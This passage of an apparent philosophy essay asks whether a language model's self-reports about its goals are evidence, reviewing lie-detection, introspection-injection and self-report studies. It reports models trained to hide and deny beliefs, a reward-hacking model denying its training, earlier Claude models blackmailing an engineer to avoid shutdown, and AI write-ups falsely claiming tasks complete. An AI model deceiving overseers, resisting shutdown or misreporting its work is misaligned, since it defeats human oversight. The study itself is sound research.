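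In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related behaviour. They count four false confessions, though their text describes five. The model said it had a goal it was not meant to disclose to users, an objective to do whatever reward models rate highly, a hidden goal about how it was scored, and a hidden objective. Yet it said no when asked about a "secret objective". If its answers had come from an inner state about a concealed aim, replacing "hidden" with "secret" should have made no difference.

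Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. It also answered yes when asked about a "hidden objective" and no when asked about a "secret objective". The yes was correct, but it gave an auditor no evidence because the original model also answered yes. When asked directly whether it had been trained to exploit these biases, the trained model answered no.

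On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, Llama-3.3-70B made three false confessions, whereas Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models made none. Llama-3.3-70B is weaker than current models, so its error rate may not apply to them.

Whether one of the four supposed errors is an error also depends on a theory of content. If a developer trained a model on a reward model's scores, someone who thinks training selects for high scores could say that the model does aim at whatever reward models rate highly, so its "yes" is true. Cooney and colleagues count the answer as false, which is the natural reading, but the answer alone can't show which reading is right.

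They also trained 13 models to hide something from users while mentioning it in their written reasoning. One model assumed that every user was a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée", but when asked whether it knew the user's gender, it said no. The assumption guided the translation and appeared in the reasoning before the denial, so the model had the information and training had taught it to deny having it.

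Three lie detectors that used activations or output probabilities were right 81 to 85 per cent of the time when a prompt told a model to lie, but only 50 to 65 per cent of the time on the models trained to lie, where guessing would give 50. A detector that used the models' written reasoning reached 82 per cent, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. A developer can't rely on such a detector if a model doesn't write down its aims.

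### Changing a state and asking about it

A more direct test of the causal link is to change something inside a model, keep the text of the question the same, and see whether the answer changes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that word. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

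At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injected pattern and named its word about 20 per cent of the time. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the word, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

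Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question of goals because it tested what a model said about its intentions. He inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into the conversation as if the model had written it, then asked whether the model had intended to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model said the word was intentional. Its claim about its intention therefore depended partly on those activations. The claim was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. This shows that a report can depend on an inner state and still misdescribe how an action came about.

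Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection test on two large open models using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent trials, but its highest rate of naming the right concept at any layer was 13.9 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. Similarly, a goal might cause a model to say that it has a goal, while its training text supplies the words "to help users".

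Even the models' detections of injected thoughts are open to doubt. At one strong setting, Qwen also said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often. Singh and colleagues left the activations unchanged and instead told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when given the option to attribute the effect to the prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish prompting from injection. They may just have been responding to anything unusual.

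Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could pass the original test. A program might print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too high, without representing its activations as activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) favours a more complex explanation. It reports that, when the hidden states change but the visible text does not, the network processes information about the change and regulates whether to express it before answering. That would make the link more than a simple rule, but it would still leave open what the state is about. Singh and colleagues decline to say whether information, function, structure or use determines this.

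### What a model knows that an outsider doesn't

Asking a model about its goals is only worthwhile if its answer adds something to what other people could find out as easily. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, build this into their definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. They object that Comsa and Shanahan's definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. His statement that he has a fever is accurate, and the fever helped to cause it, but he learned of the fever only by reading a thermometer, which anyone else could have done.

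Song and colleagues also repeated the test in which a model judges whether its own temperature setting is high or low. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then to judge their own setting. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting was. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature setting used for sentences written by itself and by the others. The models did no better than chance, and they were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's.

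This is good evidence that the models were judging the style of the text. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the temperature is outside the network. The program applies it to the network's output when choosing each token, so the network could infer the setting only from the text. A goal that steers the replies would have to be in the weights or activations, where it could affect a report more directly.

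*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

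Binder's model may have succeeded by internally working out what it would reply and then describing that reply. Singh and colleagues accept that this gives the model access an outsider lacks, but they don't regard the process as monitoring its own states. The process could still be enough for a developer, because an accurate prediction of whether the model would correct a delighted user is useful even if no state in the model represents its goal.

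### Šekrst's search for the origin of the words

The experiments so far start from a state and test whether it affects a report. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, starts from the report and traces its wording back through training. She gives two conditions for counting a machine's statement about itself as evidence that it is true. Under the reference condition, "I" must refer to the system that produces the statement. Under the causation condition, the reported state must help produce the statement.

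She illustrates the causation condition with a tape of someone saying that it is raining. The words have a clear meaning and may have been true when recorded, but a listener can't learn about today's weather from them, because today's weather did not help to cause them. A report meets the condition if it would have been different had the state been different and the prompt the same, even if the report is inaccurate.

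Šekrst studied Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of models whose developers have published copies from many stages of training. She gave the models 40 test items at 66 points in pretraining, tested OLMo 2 again after each of three later stages, and collected about 90,000 continuations. She also counted phrases in the training text. The figures below are occurrences per billion tokens, with Dolma as a close stand-in for OLMo 2's actual pretraining text.

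| Phrase | The Pile (pretraining, Pythia) | Dolma (pretraining, OLMo 2) | Instruction data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The instruction data consists of example conversations for fine-tuning, and the preference data consists of better and worse replies to the same prompts. Somebody selected this material, whereas the pretraining text is mostly whatever was on the internet. After pretraining on four trillion tokens, OLMo 2 gave "feelings" a probability of only 0.0013 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Šekrst had expected the model to have learned the usual chatbot denials by this stage, because the pretraining data, Dolma, contains conversations with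 chatbots. Fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens of instruction data raised the probability to about 0.25.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 sometimes wrote in the first person as an AI, but 74 per cent of these cases were responses to prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. Šekrst concludes that models that haven't been fine-tuned fail the reference condition, because they have learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, and the "I" refers to the character. She does not claim that fine-tuned models fail this condition, since their "I" may well refer to the deployed system.

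Her case against the fine-tuned model rests on how easily its answers change. When asked "Are you conscious?", it said no in 23 of 25 trials. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. When only asked for a one-word answer without hedging, it still said yes nine times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with activities such as jogging in a park.

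In another comparison, she asked the model about ten aspects of inner life, sometimes after telling it that it had none. It denied having an inner life in 92 per cent of those trials and in 58.8 per cent of the trials with plain questions. Much of what the model had learned to say about itself depended on the hidden markers that indicate an assistant is about to speak. When she removed them, it claimed an inner life in 32.4 per cent of its answers to the plain questions, up from 8 per cent.

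Šekrst concludes that nobody has shown that these reports meet the causation condition. She leaves open that they do, because a full account of where a sentence came from doesn't rule out that an inner state also contributed. People learn to talk about pain from others, but their reports also vary with the strength of the stimulus. There is no comparable evidence for the model. The people who ranked its replies couldn't see its inner states, so they would have favoured the same denials whether or not the denials were true. The same applies to claims of consciousness that come from training, so neither side of the debate can use the model's statements as evidence.

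Šekrst then sets three conditions for a report to be admissible as evidence. The answer must stay the same when someone rephrases the question, even misleadingly. "I" must refer to the same system throughout. Finally, either no stage of training made the wording the model's standard reply, or researchers have shown that the report depends on an inner state, which they can identify by something other than its tendency to produce such reports. She accepts Lindsey's injections as a real but unreliable example of this dependence.

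### From consciousness to goals

Šekrst's models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than leading chatbots. Her subject is consciousness, and she did not count sentences about goals. Anyone with a model's training data could easily apply her method to goals by counting how often "My goal is to help users" appears at each stage of training. If the phrase were rare in pretraining and common in the instruction data, that would explain why the model says it, whatever its goal is.

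The causation condition is easier to test for goals than for consciousness. Researchers can identify a goal from a model's behaviour, such as whether it keeps correcting mistakes when this annoys the user. They can then change the state that produces this behaviour and see whether the model's report changes too. Nobody has an equally independent way to identify consciousness in a model.

Stability under rephrasing is a harder test to apply, because a prompt can change what a model pursues. If a company instructs a model to sell upgrades and the model starts doing so, an honest report of its goal should change too. An auditor would therefore need to rephrase the question without changing the model's behaviour, since only then would a different answer count against the report.

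Meeting both of Šekrst's conditions would also not make a goal report true. Lab B's model could meet them and still misreport its goal.

### Two kinds of training effect

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, reach a similar view of self-reports from a much broader sample. They gave a questionnaire with 48 scored statements to 206 open models, of which 183 gave enough usable answers. The sample included 67 models tested both before and after fine-tuning. They explain the pattern of answers by two processes:

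- Persona installation gives a model a warm inner life that it is allowed to describe. Models come to agree with statements such as "even little things can make me happy".
- Attribution gating stops a model from claiming things about itself that developers regard as unsafe, such as distress, loss of control or an ambition to gain power. The model can still attribute them to other people.

Agreement with the warm statements rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in agreement with the unsafe statements varied much more. Fine-tuning cut agreement from 0.47 to 0.08 in one Qwen model but raised it in some others. Among fine-tuned models, larger ones tended to agree less with the unsafe statements (a correlation of −0.42), whereas size made almost no difference before fine-tuning. Plisiecki and colleagues noticed this relationship with size only during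 the analysis, so it needs confirming on new models.

Gating is clearest when models are asked to answer as a typical person. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter that agreed least with the unsafe statements scored 0.19 on the distress items when answering as themselves and 0.47 as a typical person. These models could produce the statements but did not apply them to themselves. Where Plisiecki and colleagues could follow a model through successive training stages, the largest changes came at the stage that used example conversations. Šekrst also traced the wording to that stage.

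Gating matters here because some of the statements it suppresses are about goals. If training taught a fine-tuned model to deny wanting power whatever its goals, its denial is weak evidence about them. The denial may still be true, since the same training may have removed the ambition along with statements of it. Plisiecki and colleagues leave this open because they measured only answers to questionnaires. They also had to question models that hadn't been fine-tuned differently, because those models can't follow a chat format, and this may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

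### The same results for models with equal weights

All these experiments would give the same results for the models from Lab A and Lab B, because they have the same weights. Even Šekrst's phrase counts would match, because the labs trained on the same text.

A method that translates activations into English would not distinguish the two labs' models either, because it would give the same descriptions for both, whether or not those descriptions were correct. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to identify an activation without being correct about what the activation does.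 In one test, researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded. They used the difference between the two versions to alter the activations, and the model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered state might be a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency to give certain answers.

Experimenters also have to decide what to check a report against. Atkinson and colleagues had three sets of numbers for each character: the preferences used to generate the training data, the preferences revealed by the model's choices, and the preferences the model reported. They called a report faithful if it matched the choices. Someone who thinks training determines a goal's content would instead compare the report with what training selected for. Which comparison they used made little difference in their experiment, because the model's choices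 closely matched the intended preferences. For Lab B's model, it could decide whether the report is true, and researchers can't find out which comparison to make by testing the model further.

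## Whether the model means what its developers mean

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan that counts the same income twice. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant, and the user happily borrows money to carry it out. When the developers ask the model what it is for, it answers, "My goal is to help users." They can see that something is wrong without looking at any training records, but they could explain it in two ways:

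- **False report.** The model means by "help" what its developers mean. Its goal is to please users, so its statement is false.
- **Shifted meaning.** The model's word "help" means something like pleasing people. Its goal is the same as on the other diagnosis, but its statement is true.

Real systems raise the same question. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups convince reviewers that the systems have accomplished something when they haven't. If such a system writes "The task is complete", the sentence may be false, or "complete" may have come to mean "looks complete to a reviewer".

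We can make almost any false statement true by reinterpreting one of its words, so the developers need evidence of what the model means by "help" that doesn't come from the goal report. They also have to consider the simpler explanation that the model aims to help in the ordinary sense but wrongly believes that praise helps people.

### What each diagnosis means for the developers

If the report is false, the developers can't rely on what the model says about its own goal, but they can still use its understanding of the word. They could ask another copy whether the praise helped the user, and a truthful answer would be no. If the meaning has shifted, the goal report is accurate once they translate it, but they will misread every other sentence in which the model uses the word. When it says that 95 per cent of yesterday's users got help, it may be counting only the ones who left happy.

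The diagnoses also need different corrections. If the meaning of "help" has shifted for the model, it would respond to the instruction "Help users more" by flattering them more, so the developers should say "Find the errors in the plan" instead. If the model's report is false, it already understands the instruction, and explaining the word will not change what it pursues.

Teaching the ordinary meaning to a model that lacks it would not be enough either. The model might then say, "My goal is to please users," and keep flattering them. The developers would still have to change its goal, but they would have a true description of it in plain English.

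### Three tests

The developers could test how the model uses "help" in three ways:

| Test | Expected result if the report is false | Expected result if the meaning has shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that the plan failed and that its praise was no help | It withdraws its claim to have helped | It insists that it helped, or says only that others use the word differently |
| Ask about a dentist who drills a frightened patient's tooth and a locksmith who charms a customer but leaves the door locked | The dentist helped and the locksmith didn't | The locksmith helped and the dentist didn't |
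| Show it another chatbot's flattering reply, then its own | It says that the other chatbot didn't help, whatever it says about itself | It says that both helped |

The correction test is easy to misread because a model that flatters people will accept almost any correction. The developers should include some bad corrections, such as that nothing counts as help unless the helper is paid. If the model accepts these just as readily, it is only agreeing with whatever it is told. The developers should also check whether the model acts on the corrections it accepts. Burge's patient went on to ask what was really wrong with his thigh, and a model that has changed its mind about the business plan should likewise go back and point out the double counting. If it flattered people only because it believed that praise helps, evidence that flattered users do badly should make it stop.

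New cases are a better test than familiar ones, since a model could have memorised the usual verdicts. But people may not agree on how a word applies to new cases. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that there may be no objectively correct way to extend some human concepts, though people still care how it is done. He wants AI systems to extend them in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. He also thinks a model could have a slightly different concept of honesty, "schmonesty", and still behave honestly in every case that matters. So a model that agreed with people about a thousand cases of help might still not mean exactly what they mean by the word, though its agreement would be good enough for many purposes.

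Carlsmith's hardest example is manipulation. A very capable system might need to know whether a certain way of talking to someone is manipulative. If it can predict that the person will say yes to one description of the situation and no to another, it can't find out by asking them, because its choice of description would determine the answer.

A model could also pass this test by predicting what people would say, as an atheist can predict what a congregation will call a sin. The atheist understands the word "sin", and such a model would have the ordinary concept of help. It might still use "help" differently when reporting its own goal, so it is useful to compare how it judges itself and others. The developers could show it the same flattering reply many times, labelled as its own in half of the trials. If its verdict changes with the label, the model is probably biased in its own favour,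 since the meaning of "help" should not depend on who wrote the reply. The remaining possibility is that "My goal is to help users" has become a set phrase, like "How do you do?", which nobody treats as a question. The developers could check this by asking whether the model's goal requires the user's business to succeed.

Before any testing, a false report seems a more likely explanation than a shifted meaning for an ordinary chatbot. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) argues that models trained on human text already grasp human values as concepts before developers try to align them. The argument relies on a very broad theory of meaning, in which one experience means another by picking it out, and it counts tokens as a model's experiences. Anyone who thinks meaning requires intentions will reject this. But pretraining does give a model a vast number of ordinary uses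 of "help", and rewarding it for flattery would not obviously change how it describes dentists and locksmiths. A shifted meaning is more plausible when a company has trained the model to use the word in a new way, for example by rewarding it for calling every upgrade "help".

### Agreement and deference

A model may accept its developers' corrections only because training rewarded agreement, so its acceptance may not show that it defers to them as Burge's patient defers to his doctor. If it does defer in this way, "help" in its output has the developers' meaning even if the model understands the word badly.

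A disposition that starts this way can still become deference. Children learn to accept corrections partly because adults approve when they do. Whether a model defers depends on when it accepts corrections. The patient accepts what the doctor tells him because he thinks she knows what arthritis is, and he would presumably not accept it from a stranger. A model defers in the same sense if it gives more weight to people who know the subject, asks for reasons when a correction seems absurd, and keeps to the corrected usage in later work that nobody is scoring.

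Deference about meaning also differs from obedience. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several instructions for producing good training examples. One, labelled "Deference", told the model to give people relevant information and leave important decisions to them. A model could follow this instruction perfectly while misunderstanding the word "help".

A model that defers about meaning could do so in two ways. Cappelen and Dever distinguish them in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* using an invented word, "gloobish". People might define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This is semantic deference, because the AI system is part of the word's meaning. Or people might use "gloobish" for the feature itself and rely on the system only to settle which feature that is, which Cappelen and Dever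 call metasemantic deference.

The distinction concerns people who defer to a machine, but it also applies to a model that defers to its developers. If a model's word "help" means "whatever my developers call help", then it can never correctly say that they are wrong about what helps people. If they started calling flattery "help", the model's statement "Flattery is help" would become true. Burge's patient defers in the metasemantic way. He means arthritis, not "whatever doctors call arthritis", so he could wonder whether the doctors had misunderstood the disease.

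To find out which kind of deference a model has, developers could ask it whether flattery would help people if the company decided to call it help. A competent English speaker would say no, because only the use of the word would have changed. Developers should prefer this answer, because a model that gives it could warn them that their scoring method rewards something other than help. They also have no special authority over what "help" means, since it is a word shared by all English speakers, though they can define a technical term in their product however they like.

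### Moral Twin Earth

Deference works less well for moral words. A doctor can tell a patient what arthritis is, but most people don't think anyone could settle what is good in the same way. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a version of Twin Earth to argue that Putnam's account of "water" can't be extended to "good".

They were arguing against Richard Boyd's theory of moral language. According to McPherson's *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, Boyd holds roughly that a word refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend over time to make people apply the word to members of that kind. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates people's use of "good" in this way is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, it is maximising happiness within absolute limits, such as a ban on breaking promises. People on both planets use the word in the same way to decide what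 to do and to criticise each other.

Now someone from Earth says that it was good to break a certain promise because this made people happier, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says that it was not good. They seem to disagree. In Putnam's example, by contrast, if Oscar says that his glass is full of water and his twin says that it isn't, they are talking about different liquids and both may be right. McPherson sets out the structure of the argument, which for Boyd's theory runs as follows:

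1. If Boyd is right, "good" refers to different properties on the two planets.
2. "Good" is not like "now", whose reference changes with the occasion, so if it refers to different properties, the speakers have different concepts.
3. People with different concepts can't really disagree by saying "good" and "not good".
4. The two speakers do really disagree.
5. So Boyd's theory is wrong.

Opponents of Boyd's view explain this result by arguing that, in general, a shared role in making decisions and criticising people is enough for two speakers to disagree, but not enough to give their words the same reference.

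Some critics reject step 3. David Copp and David Merli suggest that the speakers may have different concepts and still disagree about what to do. R. M. Hare used a similar case in 1952, in which a missionary and a cannibal apply "good" to very different people but both use it to commend them. McPherson warns that this reply may concede important moral concepts to non-cognitivists, who hold that moral statements express attitudes or plans instead of describing facts. In *Copping out on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (2000) answer that Copp's attempt only shows how serious the problem is.

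Others doubt step 4. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Merli argues that the example stops being convincing once it is described fully. Suppose people on both planets have finished their moral inquiries. Each side thinks it has decisive objections to the other's theory and decisive replies to the other's objections, so neither can make progress in persuading the other. We might then doubt that they are discussing the same subject. McPherson replies that if propaganda ended the inquiries, the two sides could still share a concept. If "finished" means that the inquiries went as they ought to, the two sides may disagree about that "ought" too, and the problem returns. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* also defends the argument against critics who accept that the speakers don't disagree.

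A third group looks for a theory that gives "good" the same reference on both planets. Mark van Roojen suggests that words tend to refer to the real divisions in nature. If only one such division is close to how both planets use "good", the word refers to it on both. Ralph Wedgwood proposes that the role of "ought" in making decisions fixes its reference, because anyone who believes that they ought to do something is committed to intending to do it. His proposal depends on the disputed claim that the built-in aim of intending is to choose what is worth choosing.

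Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, tries to avoid the dispute about disagreement by using examples with only one speaker. He argues that causal theories are wrong about when that speaker's moral claims are true. If he is right, replies that explain how the two planets could disagree without a shared meaning do not save Boyd's theory.

### "Harm" and "honest" in a goal report

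Suppose the developers tell the flattering model that its praise harmed the user, and the model denies it. The developers apply "harm" to whatever leaves people worse off, while the model mostly applies it to what upset its raters. On a causal theory like Boyd's, the word may refer to different things in the two uses, and the model's denial could be true. If Horgan and Timmons are right, and "harm" works like "good", the developers and the model disagree, and the model may be wrong. Different standards for applying a value word are therefore weaker evidence that its meaning has shifted than different liquids called "water" are.

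This applies only if the model uses "harm" to decide what to avoid. In a variant of the thought experiment, people on Moral Twin Earth have two words. One guides decisions as our "good" does but picks out a different property. The other applies to the same things as our "good", but nobody uses it to decide or criticise anything. The first seems the better translation of "good". By the same reasoning, a model whose choices never depend on which replies it labels harmful may not fully mean what its developers mean by "harm", even if it labels every reply correctly and so gets a perfect score on a standard classification test.

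"Harm" and "honest", however, differ from "good" because they describe as well as evaluate. Whether a user lost money is relevant to harm, and whether a speaker believed what they said is relevant to honesty. One extension of the Moral Twin Earth argument is aimed at theories that explain moral value by people's responses, much as we might explain colours by how things look. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, argues that this extension fails for basic notions such as harm and benefit. If Gert is right, human responses could still help fix what "harm" refers to.

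The descriptive part also limits how differently two speakers can use a word and still be disagreeing about the same thing. If a model counts a true but misleading answer as honest, it may disagree with its developers about honesty. But if it calls any fluent paragraph honest, it is using the word in another sense, and its developers can learn almost nothing from its claim to be honest.

### Writing the meaning down

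Developers can try to prevent such misunderstandings by explaining in writing what they mean. Askell and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as a statement of Anthropic's intentions for the model's values and behaviour. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the company uses this 20,000-word document in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. They also compare it with a legal constitution, including on the question of how closely to follow the text. Courts can argue for decades about the meaning of an unchanged phrase, and a model also has to interpret the words it reads. A long explanation with many examples can correct the model's use of one word if it already understands most English words as people do. If the meanings of many of its words have shifted together, it will misread the explanation too.

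Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training on such documents affects what a model does in very different situations. In their fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

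Misbehaviour fell more when the training examples included the assistant's reasons as well as its actions. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. It fell to about 1 per cent with a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users about dilemmas the users faced.

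These results suggest that the models learned something more general than a list of approved actions, but it is less clear that they learned what "honest" or "helpful" means. The stories may have worked by making the models more likely to play a decent character, without changing any word's meaning. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did. A model can therefore learn from a document what to say about Claude without fully applying it to itself.

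Another problem is that the new model learned from an earlier model's reading of the constitution. In the most effective experiment, Claude rewrote the example answers to fit the relevant section. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. If the earlier model had misunderstood "helpful", it could have passed on its misunderstanding in well-written answers.

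In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour but learned different values from it, because they had first been trained on documents describing different intended characters. A written explanation can therefore influence what a model takes later examples to illustrate. The two models already had different weights before fine-tuning, so an internalist can accept this result as easily as an externalist can.

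Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The documents did affect behaviour in situations similar to those they described, but these effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

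The results may differ because the models, documents and tests differed. Kutasov and colleagues mostly studied small and medium-sized models in a few kinds of dilemma, and they warn that their tests can't rule out harmful actions elsewhere. So developers can't assume that a model that follows the written meaning of "helpful" in conversation will also follow it when working alone on a company's files. They need to repeat the tests of what the model means by "help" in each setting.

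### Meanings without a human word

Under the shifted-meaning diagnosis considered so far, "help" in the model's output means pleasing people, which English can express. But Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI system's contents might match no human concept. They imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in a certain town are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor linking some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, but it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so people would hardly know what to look for.

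The same could happen to "help". Raters may have favoured replies that were partly correct, partly flattering, fairly long and neatly arranged, and the model's goal might combine these features in a way no English phrase describes. If its word "help" stood for that combination, "My goal is to help users" would be true, but the developers could not translate it.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to communicate with such a system. In bridging, people find the closest content of their own, much as a verbal description of a painting can convey part of what it shows. In integration, they learn the system's category and give it a new name. Bridging would be enough for the flattering model if its category overlapped with help in all the cases that matter, as Carlsmith's "schmonesty" does with honesty. Integration would let the developers discuss the model's actual goal, but they would probably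 have to learn the category from many examples, and they might still not know how it applies to new cases.

John Wentworth's pointers problem concerns the opposite direction, from people to machines. People care about the objects and categories in their own picture of the world. A developer wants users to get good advice and have their problems solved, but no instrument can measure either. To give a model this goal, the developer has to connect the model's training to what the developer has in mind. But the model may categorize the world differently, and some things people care about may not exist. If someone wants their ancestors' ghosts to rest in peace, even a perfectly obedient machine could not find the ghosts.

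Some of Wentworth's readers reply that language models learn human concepts from human text, so developers can pick out the right concept in English. They think the remaining difficulty is getting the model to care about it. Wentworth answers that understanding is not enough, because the training signal must also depend on the right thing. Suppose developers train an AI system to make someone press a button, and that person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The system may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

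If the flattering model's report is false, the model is in much the same position, since it has the concept of help but its training rewarded it for pleasing users. Its developers could try to use that concept by asking a copy of the model whether each reply helped and using the answers as scores in the next round of training. But the next model would be rewarded for whatever the copy called help, so the developers would first need to check that the copy doesn't flatter other models too.
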